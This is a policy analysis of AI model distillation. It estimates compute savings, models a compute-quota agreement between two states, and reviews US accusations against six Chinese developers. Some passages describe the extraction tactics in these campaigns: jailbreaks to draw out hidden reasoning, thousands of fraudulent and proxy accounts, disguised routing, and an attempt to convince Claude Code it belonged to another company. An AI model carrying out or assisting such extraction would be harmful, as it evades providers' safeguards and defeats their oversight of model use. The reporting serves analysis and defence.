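DeepSeek's choice of examples probably explains some of the difference, since about half of them were mathematics. A few billion tokens can also show a student how to work through a problem, but they can't supply all the scientific facts that GPQA requires, so the student's GPQA score depends on what its base model had already learned. The subject can't be the whole explanation, because AIME also tests mathematics and the small students do badly on it. MATH is easy enough that models of very different ability all score above 90%, and a small rise near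 the top of such a test can look like an enormous saving in compute.

The two results imply different risks for an agreement between A and B. If B wants a narrow skill that the teacher can demonstrate in full, a small compute quota may hardly delay B. If B wants a model as broadly capable as A's, the GPQA figure is the better guide to the risk.

### Estimates across a wider range of tasks

Epoch looked for models that kept their abilities across many benchmarks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so this is roughly a sixfold saving. Because Olmo 3's developers combined distillation with other improvements, Epoch treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. That bound applies only to Olmo 3, and a developer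 with a better teacher or better prompts might save more compute.

The other case is the "mini" models that OpenAI distilled from its larger ones. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch thinks this result overstates how close the mini models come to the larger ones, because they do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling many facts. OpenAI also had full access to its own teacher model, including the output probabilities and reasoning that an outside customer would not see.

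The savings are in tokens in one case and parameters in the other, and neither converts exactly into compute, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "several times". Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

The gain also narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps B more than A. Frontier developers distil their own models too. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, says they keep some models for internal use only, to generate training data. If A and B both save a factor of three, the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1. B has an advantage because it can learn from a model better than any it could build, while A has no outside model better than its own to learn from.

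### Where imitation stops

In supervised fine-tuning, the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's, so moving away from them raises the loss even when it would improve the answers. Imitation alone can therefore bring a student close to its teacher's level but does not train it to exceed that level.

Filtering loosens this limit a little. If the teacher solves a kind of problem in 60% of its attempts and B trains the student only on the correct solutions, the student may learn to solve it more than 60% of the time. If the teacher never solves it, B has no correct solutions to train on. Combining several teachers can also help. Reinforcement learning can take the student well beyond all of them, but B has to supply the compute for it. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal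 distillation from Opus.

*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) measured the limit for one narrow task, predicting which parts of a document readers pay attention to. The teacher combined the judgements of five frontier models on 10,000 documents. A student with 8 billion parameters matched the best single frontier model and kept 90% of the combined teacher's advantage over a simple baseline, but it performed slightly but measurably worse than its teacher. Tripling the number of documents barely improved a simpler student, whereas switching to the 8-billion-parameter model improved results considerably.

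The student's size also mattered in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), where the teacher was a scaffold, a program that calls a language model repeatedly. This one made between 3 and 85 calls per problem in a branching tree. The teacher nearly always improved with more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear trend. Changing the data mixture, training for longer and adjusting all the student's weights did not bring it up to the teacher's level, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. This does not contradict the limit on imitation, since the larger student may have had abilities of its own from pre-training.

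A student model can learn less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) trained small language models from scratch with teachers of increasing strength and tested how well they predicted unseen text. Students with a teacher did better than students without one, but beyond a certain point, making the teacher stronger reduced the benefit. Letting students reuse their layers for extra computation improved their predictions, but stronger teachers still helped less past that point.

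Frontier developers now compete largely on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained small agents that could consult a stronger adviser while they worked, without seeing the adviser's probabilities. An agent that consulted the adviser and was trained with reinforcement learning, but no distillation, scored 47.5 on the study's test. Fine-tuning on the adviser's responses raised the score to 55.4, and the full method, which scores the agent's own attempts, raised it to 59.8. Fine-tuning on the responses alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from distillation.

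The trained agents also did better on two other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, with no adviser available. The 4-billion-parameter agent gained about 5 points on each, and the 9-billion-parameter agent gained 9.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. This is some evidence that distilled models improve on more than the tests their developers had in mind. But both benchmarks test software work, and the gains may not carry over to medicine or law.

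B's gain would also depend on whether it could train on the teacher's full reasoning traces, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) explains why the company protects exact traces. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes the experiment behind it, in which OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work. Students given exact traces outperformed those given high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. A state that received only answers and summaries should therefore expect a smaller gain than DeepSeek's results suggest.

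All of these studies used models far smaller than the frontier, except possibly OpenAI's, whose student models may have been larger. The studies explain why gains from distillation level off, but not how large the gain would be for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### The dispute over how much distillation still matters

In February 2026 Lambert called the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A developer with no training pipeline for a capability can improve greatly by collecting answers from the leading model in that area. If the developer already has a pipeline, learning to use another model's answers is a research problem, and some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse. Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to the post-training of the leading Chinese models.

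He estimated, however, that two Chinese developers may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, and he thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, by comparison, contained 20 billion tokens. He also called distillation "a shortcut to more compute". A company that cannot buy enough chips can pay for another company's chips to produce its training data. B would be in the same position under a compute quota, because it would have money but would not be allowed to spend it on chips.

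By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Lambert thought the effect of distillation was shrinking, because fine-tuning accounted for much less of a model's improvement over its base once developers had scaled up reinforcement learning. Interconnects describes the training of Zhipu's GLM-5 as one stage of fine-tuning followed by three of reinforcement learning. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which the student model has to produce itself. Lambert still thinks distillation is useful when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead.

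A developer without a teacher model can begin by hiring specialists to write worked solutions, as US companies do, or by sampling many answers from its own model and training on the correct ones. Both are slower or more expensive than buying answers. On this view, losing access to frontier models would raise a developer's costs without stopping its progress.

Anthropic describes a much larger effect. In February, it said that competitors could use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, adds that distillation has extensively helped overseas laboratories keep pace with US companies, and gives the example of Zhipu, which it says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the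 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation in general as transferring capability with "minimal performance loss". That description fits DeepSeek's larger student models on MATH but not its smaller ones on GPQA.

The US government has made both weak and strong claims about how much capability distillation copies. In April a White House memorandum said that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. By July the administration was accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese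 models had learned from GPT systems.

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that the memorandum underrates Chinese models. His example is Zhipu's GLM 5.1, which critics allege was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. Lebovic tested both models on ten scenarios that required finding and exploiting a real vulnerability, including an account takeover at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities were not public, so Zhipu could not have trained its model on them. GLM 5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6, but not the newer Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

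If Zhipu did use Opus 4.6 as a teacher, imitation alone would not explain this result, so reinforcement learning, other teachers or Zhipu's own data must have contributed. The example shows that a student can overtake a teacher in a particular field, which matters to A, but it does not measure how much the teacher helped.

*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* gives another reason to expect a large effect. It argues that distillation improves a developer's starting position for building the next generation of models, because AI systems are becoming central to AI research. A student that can write code and run experiments would save its developer time on work unrelated to the teacher's answers. An estimate based only on the student's benchmark scores leaves out this benefit.

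The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic compares the cost of copying one capability with the cost of developing it, while Lambert asks how much of a finished model's performance comes from a teacher. A developer could copy a capability very cheaply and still get most of its model's performance from its own work. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells the models in question and supports export controls, and Lambert worked on Olmo 3 and promotes open models. Neither has published the factor that an agreement would need. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions on AI models.

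### Why the US-China gap cannot settle the dispute

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. It measures this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and accounts for their difficulty. The gap alone does not show how much distillation improves Chinese models.

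How much capability a distilled model appears to gain depends on the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. An index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, put Kimi K3 less than two months behind the frontier. A preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On difficult FrontierMath problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

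The gap was wider in cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 tasks that require a model to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading US models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached 28.5.

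The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain these weak results. A student model that copied its teacher's common behaviour but not the underlying ability might well do better on popular benchmarks than on difficult exploits. Other explanations fit equally well. Moonshot may have given cyber skills little priority, and none of its 35 published benchmarks tests them. The evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, but the public versions still have them, so a distiller would have had trouble collecting exploits to learn from.

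Even in cyber skills, the gap between open and closed models had been narrowing. Before the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on separate cyber tasks and simulated networks and concluded that the gap had shrunk during the year, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. On general capability, Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind the closed frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

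None of these figures can measure the effect of distillation alone, because too many other things influence them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and everyday help from US models. A seven-month lag is the combined result of all these factors.

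The lag also depends on the leaders' decisions. If US companies delay a release, their rivals appear to catch up without having improved. Following is also easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, either. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds Google behind the Chinese leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, and until recently US open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by eight or nine months, further than Chinese ones did.

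Separating the effect of distillation from other causes of progress requires an estimate of how Chinese models would have progressed without it. A sudden loss of access could provide a rough test. If providers' new defences cut off most of the data and Chinese progress then slowed, that would suggest distillation had a large effect, provided that chip supplies and release schedules did not change at the same time. But they were changing in November 2026, because the United States had just tightened its export rules.

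### Open-weight models as teachers

B can distil without A's API by downloading an open-weight model and using it as the teacher. This gives B the full reasoning traces and the probability of every token, so it can use the more efficient methods that a text-only API rules out. The teacher's developer cannot limit the number of requests or see what B asks. However, B has to generate the answers on its own quota or rent computing power elsewhere.

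Strong open-weight models are now available as teachers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier at the start of December, and Amazon's Ergo, a US open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure. Lambert suggests open models may be easier to distil from, since developers can modify and experiment with them. He also thinks they weaken the claim that Chinese developers depend on Claude or GPT.

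The relevant measure for an agreement is therefore the extra gain from A's model over the best open teacher. To use invented numbers, if B could multiply its effective compute by 2 with open-weight models alone and by 3 with A's API, access would add only a factor of 1.5. B could get the factor of 2 without the agreement. Any estimate needs this comparison. Epoch's "several times" is relative to training without a teacher, so it overstates what A gives away by opening its API.

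The extra gain is probably largest in fields where open models are weakest. In July that would have included exploit development, where the best US models succeeded and Kimi K3 failed. These may also be the fields where A least wants to help B. In school mathematics, by contrast, B can find many adequate teacher models, so withholding A's model would achieve little.

This comparison depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of strong models. If an agreement or a change in business strategy stopped them, the open models available as teachers would become outdated, and A's API would become more valuable to B. Open models may also be strong partly because they were distilled from closed ones. If so, restrictions on closed models would eventually weaken open models too.

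### The effective compute ratio

In the example of states A and B, A needs three months to train a new model and B needs thirty. The table shows how distillation would change this if the gain applied to all of B's training effort.

| Compute-efficiency gain | Effective training compute, A to B | Time B needs | Chips for running models, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distillation) | 10 to 1 | 30 months | 10 to 1 |
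| 2 | 5 to 1 | 15 months | 10 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 10 months | 10 to 1 |
| 6 (Olmo 3's upper bound) | 1.7 to 1 | 5 months | 10 to 1 |

A gain of 3 is a reasonable reading of Epoch's "several times". It would save B twenty months, which is a large concession if the quota was meant to keep B well behind. But A could still train three models in the time B took to train one.

The gain would be smaller if distillation helped with only part of the work. If B spends half its training compute on experiments and reinforcement learning that A's answers don't reduce, and cuts the other half by a factor of three, it needs 0.5 + 0.5/3, or two-thirds, of the original compute. The overall gain is then 1.5, the effective ratio is 6.7 to 1, and training takes twenty months. Lambert's account of the growing role of reinforcement learning is some evidence for a smaller gain.

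Distillation has the same effect on a limit on the FLOP in each training run. With a gain of 3, a run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would otherwise need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To hold capability at a certain level, negotiators would have to set the cap at a third of what it would be without distillation, and they would be guessing at the size of the gain.

Distillation does not change the last column of the table. If one unit of compute can run 100,000 copies of a model at once, B can run 100,000 copies with its one unit and A can run a million with its ten, even when the two models are equally good. B could choose a smaller student that needs fewer chips per copy, but A could distil its own model to the same size. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He argues that such a lead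 provides more AI researchers, more parallel experiments and more AI workers across the economy and the military. If distillation gave China a gain of 3, the US advantage in effective training compute would fall to 3 to 1, but its advantage in the number of copies it can run would stay at 9 to 1.

The API would partly offset that shortage while A kept it open. B's researchers could also use A's model to write code and plan experiments, which would speed up their work even if they never trained on its answers. If A cut off access, B would have only its one unit of compute to run the student on.

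The reduced ratio also applies only while B is catching up. Once B's student has learned what the best available teacher can demonstrate, B needs original research and its own reinforcement learning to go further, and the ratio for that work is 10 to 1 again. If A releases a better model through the API, B can distil again, starting with a stronger student, but it will always reach each new level after A. How far behind B stays depends largely on how soon A gives it access to each new model.

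## The accusations against Chinese developers, 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and September 2026, US companies and government agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. There is strong evidence that the developers collected the models' answers on a large scale, but far weaker evidence that those answers made much difference to their finished models. Their conduct is the closest precedent for how a treaty partner would behave, but it is an imperfect guide because nobody had promised any of the six access.

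### DeepSeek and OpenAI in 2025

In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, alerted the company, and both began to investigate. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made the investigation public on 29 January 2025, when DeepSeek had just released R1 and US technology shares had lost almost $1 trillion in value. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the group might have breached OpenAI's terms of service or got round its limits on how much data a customer could take, but they did not allege a break-in.

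In public, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done so, but gave no details. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

In April 2025 the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China used evidence from US companies to conclude that DeepSeek had very probably distilled leading US models. The committee described DeepSeek staff working under aliases and buying dozens of accounts through international banking channels. OpenAI wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It added that the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model contained structures and phrases like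 those of OpenAI's models. That resemblance is weak evidence, because any model trained on web pages could pick up phrasing from the many ChatGPT answers online by then.

DeepSeek responded to the accusations in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) attributes the model's reasoning to trial and error. The main evidence is R1-Zero, a forerunner trained without supervised fine-tuning and rewarded only for correct final answers in the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. R1-Zero was given no worked solutions at that stage, so it could not have improved then by copying a rival's.

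DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this denial as convincing as any publication could be. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought replications by other laboratories showed that its method probably didn't need them.

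DeepSeek's denial covers copied reasoning but not the allegation that it used OpenAI's models as graders, which need not leave any OpenAI text in the training data. DeepSeek did not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check the denial. The company also acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3, R1's base model, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added any on purpose. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it already produces some of the time, and V3 may have produced them more often because it had learned from OpenAI's answers. Restrictions on an API would not stop a developer from training on model answers that other people had posted.

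### Three companies' reports in February 2026

OpenAI sent the House committee a new memo on 12 February 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and said it had detected new, disguised methods of evading its defences. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes more specific allegations from the memo, including that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and sent their requests through third-party routers that hid where they came from. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and a little to Russia.

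On the same day, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model. Some of the prompts told Gemini to write its reasoning in the language of the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning traces. It blamed "commercially motivated" actors, according to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026). That description could fit developers in many countries, so the episode is weak evidence against Chinese developers in particular.

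Anthropic followed on 23 February, naming three companies that it said had together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
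| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, coordination of several tools or agents |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in each attribution, citing network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It summarised this evidence but did not publish the underlying records.

DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1 into smaller models, and some of its requests had little to do with frontier capability. For example, it asked Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

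The MiniMax campaign provides the best evidence of how quickly a distiller can switch to a new model. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. If B's engineers worked as quickly, A could delay their distillation of a new model only by withholding it.

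### The US government adopts the accusation

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes passages in which he wrote that the campaigns used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

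The memorandum came shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing and could complicate it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios wanted it to lead to more information-sharing between companies and government, coordinated defences, and possible measures against the foreign actors responsible, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. The State Department then cabled a global warning, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Anthropic had named the same three companies two months earlier, so officials may have relied heavily on its findings.

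Anthropic made its largest accusation in June, when it told the Senate that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, considerably more than the three earlier campaigns combined. Caixin Global reports about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which averages around 1,150 exchanges per account. In a memorandum the same month, the president told agencies to work with companies to protect their models from malicious distillation.

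Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Accusations followed immediately, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to steal proprietary functions from Fable. But the administration also supported open-weight models, and Axios reported that Kratsios distinguished large-scale covert distillation from legitimate distillation, which he said had a "vital role" in open innovation.

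Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, which weakens the case that it was trained on Fable's answers. Those answers can hardly have shaped Kimi K3's base model, but they could have been used in the last stages of its training, because fine-tuning takes far less time than pre-training. MiniMax had needed only a day to switch to a new teacher model.

Some US companies did not welcome the government's approach. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They called distillation an essential technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection, which they said needed targeted legal and commercial remedies. Microsoft signed even though its own researchers had reported the suspicious activity in 2024. Nvidia sells chips to developers of open models and would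 lose business under broad restrictions. In August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

### The advisory of 8 September

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA published a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. For scale, the dataset DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models contained about 4 billion tokens.

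The table combines accounts of the advisory from Caixin Global, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Z.AI is the international name of Zhipu.

| Company | Alleged teachers | Alleged use |
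|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, from late 2024 | R1 and V3; reasoning, legal work, agents |
| Moonshot | 18 US models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, from mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3; coding, mathematics, agents |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5, late 2025 | Qwen; customer service, agents |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | M2; reasoning traces, data for reinforcement learning |
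| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models, late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4; coding, agents |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Reasoning traces |

The agencies said that StepFun organised its employees' accounts into pools and spread the work among them, and that MiniMax tried to persuade Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. According to the agencies, quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies reached the models through routes that included the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and intermediaries that automatically disguised the user's data. Some used the resale networks known in China as transfer stations.

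SecureWorld's list of the models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models later that year, and the agencies may have meant those versions. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the original R1, the version that had alarmed investors.

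The agencies also called the widely quoted $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek-V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. Buying the answers would have added little to that total. At 10,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Sonnet's output in 2025, all the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost about $22,500. The agencies' objection matters only if the true cost includes a share of what US companies spent developing their models. The objection also conflicts with DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data. SecureWorld points out that the agencies relied on DeepSeek's own technical report and offered no independent estimate.

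The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web stresses that awareness is not direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory. CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged, which is stronger than the wording the other outlets quote. An agreement between states would have to cover awareness as well as direction, since a government can honestly deny ordering a campaign that it knew about and allowed to continue.

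An August Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Papers and patents can show that someone trained a model on these outputs, which providers cannot observe. But the systems were for defence, so the review is little help in judging how far distillation improved commercial models such as Kimi or Qwen.

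### How China has responded

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a neutral and common technique and has threatened countermeasures. Chinese officials in Chengdu were more conciliatory and said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft.

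The ministry is right that the technique is common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Musk had mocked Anthropic's complaint in February, accusing the company of stealing training data on a massive scale. Other critics saw irony in the complaints of companies that had trained their own models on text taken from the web without permission.

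But the US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. They object to false accounts, disguised traffic and industrial-scale collection, and calling the technique neutral does not answer those charges. Just Security responds similarly to the accusation of hypocrisy. It argues that copyright holders can sue American AI companies in American courts, and that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities out of China's military, however those companies obtained their training data.

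The value of the Chengdu offer as a basis for a deal depends on what counts as theft. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that US companies had lobbied their government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Officials could therefore promise to act against theft while maintaining that distillation is not theft.

### Whether distillation is theft in law

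Sokhansanj reaches much the same view of US law. A distiller collects only text that the model produced in answer to questions, rather than breaking into a company's servers and copying the model's weights, and it is hard to say which of the company's legal rights this infringes.

Copyright can protect a model's software, but a distiller never sees it. Copyright is unlikely to protect the model's answers, because US law does not treat an AI system as an author and protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough to it. Patents cover inventions, and training on answers does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade-secret law is a better fit, but it protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers.

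A company could reply that mass collection through thousands of false accounts reveals far more than any ordinary customer could learn. A US appeals court allowed a similar claim to proceed in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where the defendant allegedly copied many life-insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj doubts that the precedent would help an AI company, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the dispute also involved copied software code.

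Hidden reasoning traces and token probabilities would make a stronger case, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full traces or probabilities. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, but a reconstruction may differ from the original, so a provider would need to prove that the distiller had obtained the original traces.

Distillers often break the provider's terms of service. Sokhansanj argues that this is too broad a test for theft, because anyone who broke any website's rules would then be a thief. Breaking the terms is generally not a computer crime either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because he had permission to use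 the database, even though his purpose was improper.

If a provider closes a distiller's account, however, and the distiller returns under a false name or through someone else's account, it may be bypassing the kind of barrier the Act protects. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The law might therefore punish the use of the 24,000 false accounts without treating the training as an offence.

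Just Security agrees that the trade-secret theory is unsettled and considers the hacking law a better fit. But it expects that the United States could rarely enforce an indictment against someone in China, and it prefers sanctions, starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The government can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens US security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a criminal court would require.

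Zhipu's record suggests that placement on the Entity List alone is a weak deterrent. The United States listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the September advisory accuses it of distilling models released more than a year after the listing. Restricting exports of chips and software does little to stop a company from querying an API through an intermediary.

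Under promised access, B's engineers would use A's model under their own names and with A's permission. If they trained a student model on its answers against A's wishes, by Sokhansanj's reasoning they would resemble the officer in *Van Buren*, who misused a system he was entitled to enter. If US law applied, A could probably not rely on the hacking statute unless B also evaded a technical limit or a cut-off. Otherwise, A would have to rely on the agreement's prohibitions.

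### What the evidence establishes

Large-scale collection is well documented. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported it from their own records. Microsoft had noticed it earlier on OpenAI's API, and Anthropic says other companies corroborated some of its findings. The accounts agree on the methods. The Chinese replies reject the accusations in general terms and do not offer different figures.

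These sources are not fully independent of one another. The House committee relied on company statements, and Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation behind the advisory. Both companies gain if the government restrains their Chinese competitors. This justifies caution about exact figures and the larger claims built on them, but does not cast doubt on the collection itself.

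A provider can count the requests it receives, but those counts don't show how much the answers contributed to the finished models. The provider cannot see whether the customer filters the answers, trains on them, or discards them after a failed experiment. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. To establish that, they would need training records or experiments with and without the data, and the published accounts of the advisory describe neither. Even Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved a model.

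Anthropic's figures suggest that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained from distillation. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet is among China's strongest developers. DeepSeek may have needed little outside help, or it may have drawn on other models where Anthropic could not observe its use. A small dataset can also matter if it is well chosen, since fewer than 1,000 worked solutions were enough to improve a student model's mathematics considerably.

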